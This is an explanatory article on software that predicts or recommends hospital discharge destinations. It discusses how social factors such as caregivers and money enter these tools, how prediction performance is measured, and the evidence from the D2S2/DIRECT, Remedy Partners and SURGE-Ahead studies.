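# Automated decision support in hospital discharge planning and the role of social factors

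## Discharge planning, social factors and the tools that advise on them

Discharge planning means assessing what a patient will need after a hospital stay and arranging it before the patient leaves. The main decision is the discharge destination, or where the patient goes next. Most patients go home. Some need post-acute care, which is further nursing or rehabilitation at home or in a facility. Hospitals and insurers use software to help with these decisions. A decision support tool gives staff a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient, such as a likely destination or a date when care could end. The alert, score or suggestion that staff see is called the tool's prompt.

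The right discharge decision often depends on social factors, the non-medical circumstances that affect recovery, such as family support, housing, money and transport. Hospital records contain precise clinical measurements, such as potassium levels, but often don't include who will be at home with the patient on the first night after discharge.

### Who decides, and between what

The usual destinations are home without help, home with services (visiting nurses, therapists or aides), inpatient rehabilitation, and a nursing home, where people live long term. The United States also has skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. *Impact of accurate initial discharge planning and inpatient transfers of care* (Burns, Duckworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the four pathways England uses to sort discharges. Pathway 0 is a simple discharge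 or the restart of existing care, pathway 1 is home with added support, pathway 2 is a temporary bed elsewhere, and pathway 3 is a care home or other long-term bed.

A physician judges when the patient is medically ready and orders the care that follows. Nurses see how the patient copes with washing, medicines and nights. Physiotherapists and occupational therapists assess how well the patient walks, climbs stairs, dresses and cooks. A case manager, who is a hospital employee and often a nurse, coordinates the discharge, the services and the insurer's approval. Social workers book services but also have wider duties. *MedSWFlow* (2026), which describes an AI workflow for drafting social workers' case plans, lists discharge planning alongside financial assistance, crisis intervention and negotiation with caregivers, the relatives or friends who give unpaid help. Social workers' central task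 is the social-work assessment, in which they explore circumstances, wishes, resources and risks with the patient and family.

Responsibility for discharge planning varies. In US hospitals, nurse or social-work case managers typically complete the planning assessment, according to a trade guide, *The Conditions of Participation for Discharge Planning*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows a registered nurse, a social worker or another qualified person to supervise the plan. *Factors associated with post-acute discharge location after hospital stay* (Zimmermann, Koné and colleagues, 2019) describes a Zurich hospital where social workers advised on referrals in line with the recommendations of physicians and nurses and the wishes of patients and relatives. Swiss patients can enter a rehabilitation clinic only after their health insurer approves the cost.

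All this takes time, so hospitals want a good guess early. Burns and colleagues looked at 65,491 stays at University Hospital Southampton. About three quarters of patients whose first planned pathway differed from the final one stayed past their expected discharge date, compared with 18.6% of the others. After adjustment for age, illness and ward moves, a wrong first plan was still associated with 2.7 times the odds of delay. The wrong plan surely doesn't cause all of that delay, since a patient who suddenly gets worse will both need a different plan and stay longer.

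### One condition, several plans

Ruth is an invented patient, aged 79. She came in with pneumonia and is medically ready to leave. She walks slowly with a frame, cannot yet bathe without help and has new medicines to keep track of. She lives alone up a flight of stairs and is behind on her rent. Her daughter Anna lives forty minutes away, works nights, and has told a nurse that she will see what she can do.

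Ruth's discharge plan depends on more than the condition of her lungs, which is the same in each of the following cases. If she has a healthy husband at home, the plan is easy, and she goes home with visits from a therapist. If Anna can stay for two weeks, Ruth can still go home, but the plan must include care from the third week. If Anna cannot come and Ruth cannot pay an aide, a short stay in a facility starts to look safer, provided someone pays for it. Ruth may also hate the idea of a facility and want to go home even though she understands the risk.

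In *Can I Discharge My Stroke Patient Home After Inpatient Neurorehabilitation?*, Ottiger, Lehnick and colleagues (2020) studied 555 stroke patients in Switzerland. Staff rated each patient on 45 everyday activities from 1 to 5, giving totals from 45 (fully dependent) to 225. Patients living alone and those living with family had almost identical median scores at discharge, 180.8 and 179.1, but 31.4% of those living alone went to a nursing home, compared with 10.5% of those living with family. The score that best separated patients who went home from those who went to a nursing home was 158 for people living alone and 130 for people living with family. A score of 145 would therefore suggest a nursing home for a patient living alone and home for one living with family.

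The cut-offs should be interpreted with some caution. The patients living alone were older, with a median age of 72 against 67. More importantly, the team used the score as a basis for the meeting with patient and relatives that settled the destination, so some of the close fit between score and destination reflects the score's influence on that decision. Living with family also does not establish that anyone in the household can provide physical help, such as lifting the patient out of a bath.

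### An empty field is not a "no"

Ruth's record lists Anna as the emergency contact and contains nothing else about help at home. Anna may have agreed to move in, she may have refused, or nobody may have asked her. Only a refusal would be evidence that Anna won't help, and even then a neighbour might help instead.

Ku, Dillon and Fields (2025), in *Using Electronic Health Record to Identify Caregivers of People With Dementia*, screened the charts of 1,698 hospitalized people with dementia and found a caregiver identified in 111. Some of the other 1,587 surely had caregivers too, but the record had no structured place for one beyond the emergency contact, and hospital units differed in what they wrote down. Martin, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Identification of Caregivers of Patients Living With Dementia*, cite an estimate that in 2019 US hospital staff asked patients to name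 a family caregiver about half the time, and some patients who were asked named nobody.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every listed relative can help. In Martin and colleagues' group of 789 people with dementia, 95% had at least one name in the contact fields. The researchers call the people listed "known contacts" because they are not always caregivers. *Improving How Caregivers of People Living With Dementia Are Identified* started from 22 people who were caregivers and found 20 of them in the contacts tab, which gave their names and relation to the patient but not what they did for the patient. So a caregiver and a distant cousin can look alike in the record. A listed daughter may be ill, unable to leave her job, on bad terms with her mother, or willing to shop but not to help with the toilet.

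Clinicians distinguish between a relative's presence, readiness to support and ability to support. *Social Isolation and Social Support Influence Health Service Utilisation and Survival* (Freak-Poli, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a review of heart and stroke patients in Australia and New Zealand, includes a survey that asked 21 stroke consultants what affects their decision to send a patient to rehabilitation. The survey listed these three factors separately. A database column headed "caregiver" that takes only 1 or 0 cannot record these differences, or that nobody asked. Software that turns blanks into zeros would record Ruth as having no caregiver, while software that counts contacts would record her as having one. Both would be guesses, but a prompt based on either would not show that.

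### Five ways into a tool

Social factors enter a tool most directly as inputs. *Predictive validation of a questionnaire for the assessment of social care needs* tested the Geriatric Discharge Complexity Score in a hospital in Treviso, Italy. The score has eight items. Three concern family (marital situation, children or grandchildren, another caregiver), two concern living conditions and earlier referrals to social services, and three are clinical. Staff gathered the information by interviewing the patient or caregiver. But an item on whether a child exists would improve Ruth's score because she has Anna, whatever Anna decides.

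When a record lacks a fact, developers often use a proxy, a recorded item that stands in for it. Mayo Clinic researchers studying nursing-home placement noted that records rarely hold detailed social information, so they used an index built from housing data in place of socioeconomic status. Proxies can be weak. *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* reports that adding a neighbourhood vulnerability index to clinical data did not improve prediction of readmission, an unplanned return to hospital, within 90 days. Freak-Poli and colleagues advise against using marital status or living alone as proxies for family help, because in their review neither matched the findings on social support itself.

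Social factors can also enter a model through its training label, the outcome it learns to reproduce. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (Duckworth, Burns and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Southampton that predicts a patient's English discharge pathway on arrival. Its inputs include age, manner of arrival, the presenting complaint and earlier stays. It had no access to free-text notes, and the researchers say it cannot capture a conversation with the family. But its label was the last pathway the clinical team registered before discharge, which reflects such conversations. The model therefore learned from the effects of family circumstances without data on the circumstances themselves. For a new patient, it can offer something like an average over past patients who resembled her on paper but whose family circumstances differed.

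Social factors can also be used more modestly, to trigger discharge planning. In *Framework and components for effective discharge planning system*, a panel of experts rated items that should prompt planning soon after admission, including living alone, being alone only during the day or only at night, and having someone to provide care. A flag based on these items prompts someone to check the patient's circumstances rather than recommending a destination, which seems the best use of a fact as unreliable as the one in Ruth's contact field.

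A tool may also leave the factor out entirely. Myszenski, Divine and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Categories for Discharge Planning Using AM-PAC "6-Clicks" Basic Mobility Scores*, tested how well a short mobility score predicts discharge destination in 3,739 medical inpatients. Ruth and a married woman who moves equally well would be in the same risk category. This isn't a defect in a mobility score, as long as staff remember that it doesn't account for social factors.

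### What goes with destination

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Identifying Key Predictors of Appropriate Discharge Destinations for Older Inpatients* (Leinert, Fotteler and colleagues, January 2026), a scoping review, which maps a literature without pooling its results. The researchers screened 22,382 records and kept 181 studies, 171 quantitative and 10 qualitative. In the quantitative studies, age was the most frequent predictor, accounting for 80 of the 723 factors that raised the chance of some destination. Dementia and trouble with tasks such as shopping or handling money were associated with discharge to a nursing home, while good scores for mobility and daily activities were associated with discharge home. The researchers also identified the set of topics that best matched the combinations in the literature. It has eight topics: social support, cognition, daily activities,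 mobility, demographics, primary diagnosis, other illnesses and details of the hospital stay.

The ten qualitative studies, mostly interviews, yielded 98 predictors, of which 27 (28%) concerned patient or caregiver involvement and 7 (7%) social support. Involvement includes discussing the plan in good time, checking whether the patient can manage and respecting the patient's preferences. Leinert and colleagues remark that quantitative studies hardly use it as a predictor. This is probably because staff involve patients through conversation, and records have no field for it.

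These percentages, including the 7% for social support, measure how often factors appeared, not how much they influenced discharges. The interview studies are also old, mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s, and the search ended in February 2022. The main quantitative analysis left out factors that make a destination less likely, and the researchers thought lack of a caregiver was one of the relevant ones. An earlier review of new care-home admissions from hospital, *Predicting discharge to institutional long-term care following acute hospitalisation*, covered 354,985 people and found that its studies rarely or never reported social support, family and patient wishes, or the cost of care. Studies that do examine social factors find that they are predictive. *Predicting the need for supportive services after discharged from hospital* rates as high quality the evidence that the absence of an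 informal caregiver predicts a need for services, and *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges* lists the family's readiness at home and personal finances among the predictors after stroke.

The largest direct study is *Using machine learning to identify social determinants of health* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the records of 134,807 patients in a large multistate US health system to identify which factors, including self-reported social ones, predicted discharge to a skilled nursing facility rather than home. They built their models on three quarters of the sample and tested them on the rest. Because some answers were missing, they chose variables with statistical methods designed for incomplete data. This is a sound way to find patterns across a population, but it cannot establish an individual patient's circumstances.

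The final models had between 11 and 15 variables. The social ones were financial resources, social connection, transportation needs, employment, nutrition, physical activity, alcohol consumption and dental checks. The others were marital status, education and an index of other illnesses. Ren and colleagues single out the lack of a spouse or life partner, and they suggest targeting nutrition, activity and transport to get more people home. The study's design doesn't support that suggestion, because a retrospective study can show that people with transport problems more often go to a facility, but not that arranging a ride would have sent them home.

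### Where people go and where they should go

The dental check probably predicts discharge destination because it is correlated with something else, perhaps money or general health. That is good enough for a forecast but not for a recommendation, since missing the dentist is no reason to send Ruth to a nursing facility. Leinert and colleagues write of predictors of "appropriate" destinations, but their quantitative studies only had to show a statistical association with a destination. They suggest that people over 80 may go to nursing homes instead of rehabilitation partly because places are scarce and partly because staff underrate their potential to improve.

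The clearest case comes from Zurich, where Zimmermann and colleagues used the records of 660 patients aged 50 and over to compare those discharged to rehabilitation with those discharged to a Swiss form of short-term nursing care, which charges patients for room and board and probably offers less therapy. After adjustment for age, delirium and other factors, patients with supplementary insurance had 2.5 times the odds of getting rehabilitation, and each extra point on a four-point scale of social contacts raised the odds by about half. The researchers argue that neither insurance nor the size of a social network should influence this choice, and they suspect that relatives help patients press for what they want. A model trained on these records would reproduce the pattern quite accurately, steering patients with less insurance or fewer social contacts towards the option that costs them more.

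Policy also affects the labels. At Southampton, the share of patients on pathway 1 rose around March 2022 and the share on pathway 3 fell. Duckworth and colleagues attribute this to a probable change in discharge policy, and the patients themselves had presumably not changed so quickly. To learn where someone like Ruth should go, one would have to know how similar patients fared after going to different places, and what those patients wanted.

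### Measuring a prediction

In Ren and colleagues' sample 8.72% of patients went to a skilled nursing facility. A "tool" that answered "home" for everybody would therefore be right 91% of the time and useless. Take 1,000 invented patients with roughly that mix, and a tool that flags 150 of them as likely to need a facility:

| | Went to a facility | Went home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
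| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, which here is 880 of 1,000 (60 plus 820), or 88%. Predicting "home" for every patient would be more accurate, at 91%, but would identify none of the patients who go to a facility. Sensitivity is the share of facility patients whom the tool flags, 60 of 90, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 60 of 150, or 40%, so a case manager who acts on every flag will start facility paperwork mostly for patients who go home.

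Flagging more patients catches more of the 90 but usually adds false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the cut-off should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Flagging everyone with at least a 10% chance means accepting up to nine false alarms for each correct flag. That may be fine if a flag leads to a chat with a social worker, but much less so if it leads to a bed request.

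The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who went to a facility got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. If two facility patients scored 0.6 and 0.3, and three home patients scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the facility patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ren and colleagues' models reached about 0.77. The prognosis website ePrognosis describes the same measure in everyday words, stating that its *Deardorff Post-acute SNF Mortality and Home Discharge Index* correctly sorts people who went home successfully from people who didn't 73% of the time. That figure refers to pairs of patients, though readers will easily mistake it for accuracy, the share of individual patients classified correctly.

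A tool is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If 100 patients each get a 20% forecast, about 20 should end up in a facility. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 does not change the AUC, though a patient at 60% risk would then appear to be at 0.6%. Ren and colleagues report good calibration.

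A score can predict one outcome much better than another. Among the Swiss stroke patients living with family, a score above 130 had a positive predictive value of 98.6% for going home. Scores of 130 or below were a poor guide, since the published percentages imply that 30 of the 69 patients in that range also went home. For these patients, a low score was a reason to talk to the family but not a basis for booking a nursing home.

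At Southampton, the model reached an AUC of 0.915 for predicting which patients would need any onward care. Clinicians who made an assessment in the first 24 hours correctly identified 98% of the patients who needed none, compared with 86% for the model. Combining the clinician's first assessment with the model's probabilities raised the AUC to 0.936. The combined version also identified 41% of the patients who would need a temporary bed, compared with 15% for clinicians alone, but it produced more false alarms.

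All of these numbers are calculated with the recorded destination as the right answer. If nobody calls Anna, and Ruth goes to a facility, a tool that predicted the facility is counted as correct. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model to support decisions, and that a test of usefulness has to include the consequences of the model's errors.

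## DIRECT: referral advice built from experts' judgements

A model trained on where patients went will reproduce a hospital's referral habits, good and bad. Kathryn Bowles, a professor of nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues instead gave experienced clinicians written descriptions of real patients, asked whether each patient should have been referred to post-acute care, and used the answers as training labels for an algorithm. The first version was the Discharge Decision Support System (D2S2), and its successor is the Discharge Referral Expert System for Care Transitions (DIRECT).

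*Discharge Decision Support System for Post Acute Care Referral* (2013), the university's patent application for D2S2, cites older studies that gave reason to distrust the habits. In one, discharge planners visited 94% of patients who lived alone but only 40% of those who lived with someone. In another, women were a quarter as likely as men with the same functional limitations to get a referral for home care.

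### Eight experts and 355 written cases

The group wrote case studies of 355 patients aged 65 and over from six hospitals. Of these, 208 had been in the control groups of three finished trials, and the researchers recruited the other 147 because the experts wanted a wider range of diagnoses. Every case study had the same headings, covering illness, mood, daily functioning, family, the home and money. The family section included whether a caregiver was available, able and willing.

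One sample case is a 66-year-old widower with lung disease and heart failure who lived with a friend. The friend did his shopping and most of his errands, and the patient felt he could call on him whenever necessary. The house had stairs and no bathroom on the kitchen level. The patient's income was between $5,000 and $10,000 a year. Much of this detail came from research interviews, so the experts probably knew more about the patients' lives than a busy case manager would find in a chart.

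Two physicians, two nurses, two social workers and two physical therapists judged the cases online, without seeing what the hospital had decided. They voted on whether to refer each patient, and gave a destination and their reasons. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons with the names removed and voted again, up to three times. They still disagreed about more than a quarter of the patients after the final vote. For 91 of these patients, the researchers took the answer of a majority of at least five experts as correct. The votes on the other 12 ended in a tie, which the experts settled in person.

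The researchers told the experts to judge clinical need and ignore barriers such as the type of insurance or Medicare's rule that patients must be homebound to get skilled home care. (Medicare is the US public insurance programme for older people.) The advice built on these judgements therefore indicates which patients could use more care, not whether they could get it or pay for it.

For the 350 patients with both decisions on record, the experts recommended 282 referrals (81%) and the hospitals had made 101 (29%). The experts would have referred 183 patients whom the hospitals had not, while the hospitals had referred only two whom the experts would not have. Bowles told Relias Media, in *Too few chronic patients referred to post-acute care*, that the experts referred 56% more patients, but the gap is wider in the patent application's counts, where the experts made nearly three times as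 many referrals, a difference of 52 percentage points.

The experts recognized risk in the 183 patients whom only they would have referred. Within 12 weeks, 23.5% of these patients were back in hospital, compared with 6.2% of those whom nobody would have referred. But the patients who did get a referral came back nearly as often, at 20.2%. They were older and more dependent to begin with, so this doesn't show that the services were useless, but it does make the study much better evidence that the experts could spot fragile patients than that a referral would have kept those patients out of hospital. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes for each case, and recommending a referral had no downside for them.

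### What became of family and money

The researchers next looked for the patient characteristics that best predicted the experts' votes. Of the patients whom the experts would have referred, 48% had an income below $20,000 a year, compared with 20% of those whom neither the experts nor the hospital would have referred. But income dropped out of the statistical model, probably because the poorer patients were also sicker and less mobile, and the model already included that information.

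Six predictors remained in the model, which also adjusted for age. Major trouble walking multiplied the odds of an expert referral by 6.5, and having no help or only intermittent help multiplied them by 3. The other predictors were self-rated health, length of stay, depression and the number of other illnesses. The model reached an AUC of 0.86. It flagged 87.6% of the patients the experts would have referred and about a third of those they would not have. These figures measure agreement with the panel, since the panel's votes were the label.

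D2S2 is a points score based on this work. It has two versions, one for patients who can answer questions and one for patients who are severely cognitively impaired or cannot speak.

| Item | Patient can answer | Severely impaired or cannot speak |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.5 for minor restrictions, 2 if equipment or a person is needed | same |
| Stay of 8 days or more | 3 | 3 |
| Self-rated health | 1 if good, 1.5 if fair or poor | same |
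| Other illnesses | 0.5 for two or three, 1 for four or more | same |
| Aged 80 or over | 1.5 | not used |
| Two questions on depression | up to 2 | not used |
| Caregiver not available whenever needed | not used | 1 |
| Income below $20,000 a year | not used | 1 |
| Refer if the total is | above 3 | 3 or more |

Surprisingly, the version for patients who can speak for themselves has no caregiver item, although lack of help had tripled the odds of a referral in the experts' model. The patent application doesn't explain this omission or why the other version includes a point for income. That point is very unlikely to come from the 355 cases, because nearly all of those patients had normal cognition and income had dropped out of the model.

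Suppose Ruth has spent five days in hospital, has two other illnesses, calls her health good and is not depressed. She gets 2 points for the walking frame, 1 for her self-rated health and 0.5 for the illnesses, for a total of 3.5, so D2S2 recommends a referral. Her score would be the same if she had a healthy husband at home and no overdue rent.

Only one version of D2S2 therefore kept a financial factor, and it is worth a single point. A low income adds that point towards a referral, but the score does not account for whether the patient can afford the care that follows.

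### The two-step algorithm

DIRECT is based on a new and larger set of 1,496 case studies, which Bowles, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2016) describe in *Using Electronic Case Summaries to Elicit Multi-Disciplinary Expert Knowledge about Referrals*. Teams of three experts judged the cases, which were drawn from electronic health records. The experts again came from medicine, nursing, social work and physical therapy, but this time from across the United States. They recommended a referral for 80% of the patients, while the hospitals had referred 67%. The gap is far smaller than in the first study, but the patients were different, so it's hard to know whether hospitals had improved.

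Social workers recommended referral less often than physicians and nurses did. They may have thought more about what a family could already do, or required greater need before recommending referral. The make-up of a team could therefore affect the label. A team of three cannot include all four professions, so some of the answers DIRECT learned from may have involved no social worker.

Bowles, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse Generated EHR Data Supports Post-Acute Care Referral Decision Making*, report that there were 171 experts and describe the two-step algorithm built from their judgements. The first step recommends for or against a referral. If it recommends one, the second step chooses between home care and a facility. D2S2 had only the first step because the original panel chose home care for 88% of its referrals, which left too few other cases to learn from.

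According to Young (2021), in *Discharge Algorithm Improves Transitions, Results*, an article based on an interview with Bowles, the most common inputs are:

- functional status
- cognition
- caregiver status
- earlier admissions
- other illnesses
- access to the house and its condition

DIRECT again includes information about the caregiver and adds information about the home, so Ruth's flight of stairs could now affect the advice. But D2S2 required someone to question the patient or a representative, while DIRECT takes its data from the hospital's databases. Its caregiver item can be no better than what a nurse has entered, and Bowles herself says that such information may be scattered through the chart or unknown.

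Income is not on the list, and Bowles told Young that the algorithm did not take insurance or homebound status into account. The list covers only the most common inputs, so the rules may include a less common financial one, but there is no good evidence that DIRECT kept finances as a factor. The omission matters once staff offer the service, because some patients refuse it when their insurance is inadequate or they cannot afford their share of the cost. Others refuse because they don't want a stranger in the house. Among men, the most common reason for refusing was that their spouse would look after them.

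### Readmissions before and after

The first trial of D2S2 took place on the medical wards of one urban university hospital. For eight months, researchers scored 281 patients aged 55 and over without sharing the results. They then trained the staff and, for the next year, shared the scores of another 252 patients with the discharge planners.

| Readmitted | Scores withheld | Scores shared |
|---|---|---|
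| High-risk patients, within 30 days | 23% | 17% |
| High-risk patients, within 60 days | 34% | 25% |
| Low-risk patients, within 30 days | 18% | 16% |
| Low-risk patients, within 60 days | 27% | 24% |

After the tool was introduced, readmissions of high-risk patients fell by 6 percentage points at 30 days and by 9 at 60 days. This before-and-after comparison cannot establish how much of the fall, if any, the tool caused. Staff may have changed, another programme may have started, or the second group of patients may have been less likely to be readmitted anyway.

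Readmissions also fell among low-risk patients, by 2 and 3 points, although the tool recommended no referral for them. If whatever helped them helped the high-risk patients equally, the tool could account for roughly 4 points of the 6-point drop among high-risk patients and 6 points of the 9-point drop. The numbers are also small, since 6 points is about ten of the 175 high-risk patients in the second phase.

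The two high-risk groups also differed at the start. Patients in the second phase had more illnesses and more emergency admissions, which should have led to worse outcomes. But half of them had not been in hospital during the previous six months, compared with about a third of the first group, which should have had the opposite effect. The researchers adjusted for these differences and still found a significant change in the gap between high-risk and low-risk patients. They also note that the hospital's other programmes for discharged patients had started before the study and stayed stable. The independent review *What is the evidence for the management of patients along the pathway* nevertheless lists other interventions as a possible explanation and notes that the trial covered a single hospital.

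Bowles's group didn't randomize patients because each discharge planner looks after many patients on the same ward, and a planner who learns from the tool's advice on one patient may apply the lesson to the next. That is a fair objection. Randomizing whole wards would have avoided much of the problem but required more wards.

Bowles, Chittams and colleagues (2015), in *Successful electronic implementation of discharge referral decision support has a positive impact*, describe moving D2S2 from paper in one hospital to software in three, again without random assignment. *Reducing Hospital Readmission Rates*, a briefing from the American Association of Colleges of Nursing, credits the software with helping to cut readmissions by 35% at 30 days and 26% at 60 days. Bowles had a commercial interest in the tool, having co-founded RightCare Solutions, which sold it, in 2011. As MedCity News reported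 in *RightCare Solutions finds exit with naviHealth acquisition*, the company was later acquired by naviHealth, the firm behind the insurers' forecasting tool nH Predict.

DIRECT had a bigger test, in two hospitals. *New decision support algorithm improves discharge outcomes* (Mathias, 2018) describes a four-month control phase with 3,302 patients and a six-month intervention phase with 5,006. The software ran in both phases, but clinicians saw its advice only in the second. They received it within 24 hours of admission, with updates twice a day. DIRECT recommended post-acute care for 24–25% more patients than the clinicians referred.

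The share of patients with a referral did not change significantly once clinicians could see the advice, but readmissions fell at every interval measured, from the same day to 30 days. Return visits to the emergency department stayed the same. The patients who got referrals in the second phase differed from those in the first, so one explanation is that the same amount of care went to people who needed it more. This is plausible, and it would be a good result because a hospital could achieve it without buying more care.

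But the study's design leaves other explanations open. If the phases ran back to back, they covered different months of the year, and patients in winter differ from those in summer. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups with a propensity model, which uses recorded characteristics to estimate how likely a patient was to be in each group. Such a model cannot adjust for facts that nobody recorded, such as whether a daughter had agreed to stay.

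### When the clinician agrees with the tool

The largest effects in the DIRECT study appeared where the algorithm recommended a referral and the clinician made one. This does not show that the advice works when people follow it, because clinicians do not agree or disagree with it at random.

Suppose a tool recommends sending 200 hypothetical patients home, where 150 have reliable help and 50 do not, but the record doesn't show which. The case manager finds out by talking to the families. She sends the 150 home and overrides the tool for the other 50, who go to a facility. Suppose also that, wherever they go, 10% of patients with reliable help and 30% of those without it return to hospital. The readmission rate will then be 10% when she agreed with the tool and 30% when she overrode it. But the tool made no difference, because she would have made the same decisions without it. Help at home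 affected both whether she agreed with the tool and whether patients were readmitted, which statisticians call confounding.

Comparing the "agreed" patients before and after the tool arrived does not solve this problem, because the advice can change who is in that group. The earlier group contained patients whom clinicians referred unaided, while the later one also included patients they referred because of the prompt. If the added patients were at lower risk, the group's readmission rate would fall even if no individual patient did better.

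### A Medicare study of another algorithm

A larger study of a different tool shows how much results can depend on the comparison. Whitcomb and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Decision Support for Hospital Discharge Disposition With Outcomes*, examined an algorithm from Remedy Partners, which helped hospitals take part in a Medicare bundled-payment scheme. The scheme tied a hospital's finances to the total cost of a stay and the care that followed over 90 days. The algorithm recommended home, home with an agency's services, or a facility.

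DIRECT's inputs were walking, daily activities, cognition, therapy needs, nursing needs and the availability of a capable caregiver. The developers left out stairs and social determinants (social factors) to keep the tool easy to use.

Bowles's experts ignored insurance and wanted more referrals than hospitals were making. Remedy's tool, which came out of a payment scheme that rewards lower spending, recommended a facility for fewer patients than went to one (28.9% against 38.7%). Neither figure shows which tool was right, but a hospital choosing between them would also be choosing whether to treat too few referrals or too much facility care as the problem at discharge.

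Staff used Remedy's tool on 15,887 patients, and 64% went to the destination it recommended. After adjustment, spending over 90 days was $860 lower for these patients than for the rest, and their odds of readmission were 8% lower. Emergency visits did not differ between the two groups.

The result is harder to credit to the tool when the mismatches are split by direction. Patients whose care matched the advice cost $4,802 less and had fewer readmissions than the 3,603 patients who got more intensive care than the tool recommended. Part of that saving arises because the 90-day costs include the facility stay itself. But the matched patients cost $6,417 more than the 2,066 patients who got less care than recommended, with no significant difference in readmissions. If the $860 saving is attributed to following the advice, the extra $6,417 should be too. More likely, discharge teams could often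 tell who would manage with less care, and Whitcomb and colleagues themselves suggest that a team's decision to choose less intensive care is probably safe.

They also compared all the patients for whom staff had used the tool, whether or not anyone followed its advice, with 132,498 for whom staff had not. In this comparison, the benefit disappeared. Spending was $221 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the odds of readmission were almost the same. But hospitals chose whether to adopt the tool, and staff chose when to use it. The patients they picked had longer stays and may have been sicker, which could have hidden a real benefit.

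The savings also cover only what Medicare's hospital and medical insurance paid. If Anna took unpaid leave to keep Ruth out of a facility, the claims would show a cheaper episode but not Anna's lost wages. Four of the study's authors were current or former employees of Remedy Partners, and the company had paid the fifth for work on the paper.

### After the trials

The results for D2S2 and DIRECT are now dated. Young reported in 2021 that dozens of hospitals had used the first-generation software, but there is little public evidence of routine use of DIRECT since then, and neither tool appears to have been tested in a randomized trial. Such trials are feasible in this field. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 116 randomized trials of interventions that work through electronic records and found a 17% lower risk of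 readmission within 30 days. That average covers a wide range of interventions, and according to the paper it remains unclear which components reduce readmissions, so the average cannot replace a trial of referral advice.

Researchers have continued to use the expert-panel method. O'Connor, Brace and Bowles (2023), in *Innovating Home-Based Care Through Home Health Discharge Decision Support*, applied it to discharge from home care. Teams of two nurses and a physician, with no social worker, judged from 500 case studies whether older people should leave the service or continue. The developers of SURGE-Ahead, a tool for older surgical patients, also chose expert advice, from geriatricians, as their training label.

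## SURGE-Ahead: a model trained on geriatricians' recommendations

Surgical wards treat many frail older people but often have no geriatrician, a physician who specializes in their care. SURGE-Ahead, a project at Ulm University Medical Center in Germany, is developing software to provide some of that expertise. Its dashboard advises surgical staff on caring for older patients, for instance on preventing delirium, and suggests a discharge destination. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* (Kocar, Rieger and colleagues, July 2026) presents the model that makes this suggestion.

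Like DIRECT, the SURGE-Ahead model was trained on experts' recommendations, whereas the model in NYU Langone's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* was trained on where patients actually went. A geriatrician in Ulm met every patient for SURGE-Ahead, while Bowles's experts for DIRECT judged written cases.

### Two geriatricians and 169 patients

The data come from a companion study, *Standard-of-care vs expert-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* (Leinert, Brefka and colleagues, 2025), which followed 169 patients aged 70 and over from three surgical departments between February 2023 and March 2024. All had scored at least 2 on the ISAR, a short screening test for older people at risk. Their average age was 80.5, and nearly half lived alone. The study excluded people who had limited ability to communicate, spoke too little German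 or were likely to stay fewer than three nights. Its results therefore provide little information about patients who need someone else to speak for them.

Within three days before discharge, a geriatrician visited each patient, considered their test results, nursing needs and wishes, and recorded a recommended destination. The surgical team did not see this recommendation. At the end of the study, two geriatricians reviewed all the cases again with the full chart and information on how each patient had fared three months later. Their final recommendations became the training labels.

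The four possible recommendations were home, a rehabilitation facility, a nursing home and an acute geriatric care unit. The last, an option for patients in Germany, is a hospital ward that continues medical treatment and can start rehabilitation early.

| | Where patients went | Where the geriatricians would have sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 104 | 79 |
| Acute geriatric care unit | 41 | 75 |
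| Rehabilitation facility | 5 | 9 |
| Nursing home | 17 | 6 |
| Other hospital | 1 | 0 |

(The published counts of actual destinations add up to 168, one short.) The surgical team's decision differed from the geriatricians' final answer for 45 patients (27%). The geriatricians thought only two of the 45 went somewhere that provided more care than they needed. So this panel's disagreements, like those of Bowles's panel, were mostly about too little care after discharge.

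### What went with a mismatch

Three months after discharge, the 45 patients were doing worse than the 124 whose destination had matched the advice.

| By three months | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Back in hospital | 9.7% | 24.4% |
| Lower score for daily activities | 23.4% | 48.9% |
| Lower score on a mobility index | 21.0% | 35.6% |

The mismatched patients were older and frailer to begin with, but all three differences remained statistically significant after adjustment for age and frailty. Other outcomes, including a second mobility score and moves into a nursing home, did not differ significantly. At 15 months, no outcome differed significantly, though by then 58 of the 169 patients had died or could not be interviewed.

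The wrong destination may not have caused the harm, although Leinert and colleagues lean toward that conclusion. They did not record why the surgical team chose differently. A unit may have been full, or an insurer may have been slow to approve rehabilitation. A patient who had to go home because no bed was free could have had other problems that no adjustment captured.

Some of the link between mismatches and readmissions could also come from the way the geriatricians set the labels, because at the final review they know which patients were readmitted. For example, a woman might go home as the geriatrician recommended and be back in hospital two weeks later. At the final review, the geriatricians may well decide that she should have gone to the geriatric unit. Her discharge then changes from a match to a mismatch, and her readmission counts as one that followed a mismatch. Repeating the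 analysis with only the recommendations from before discharge would show how much of the link comes from this relabelling.

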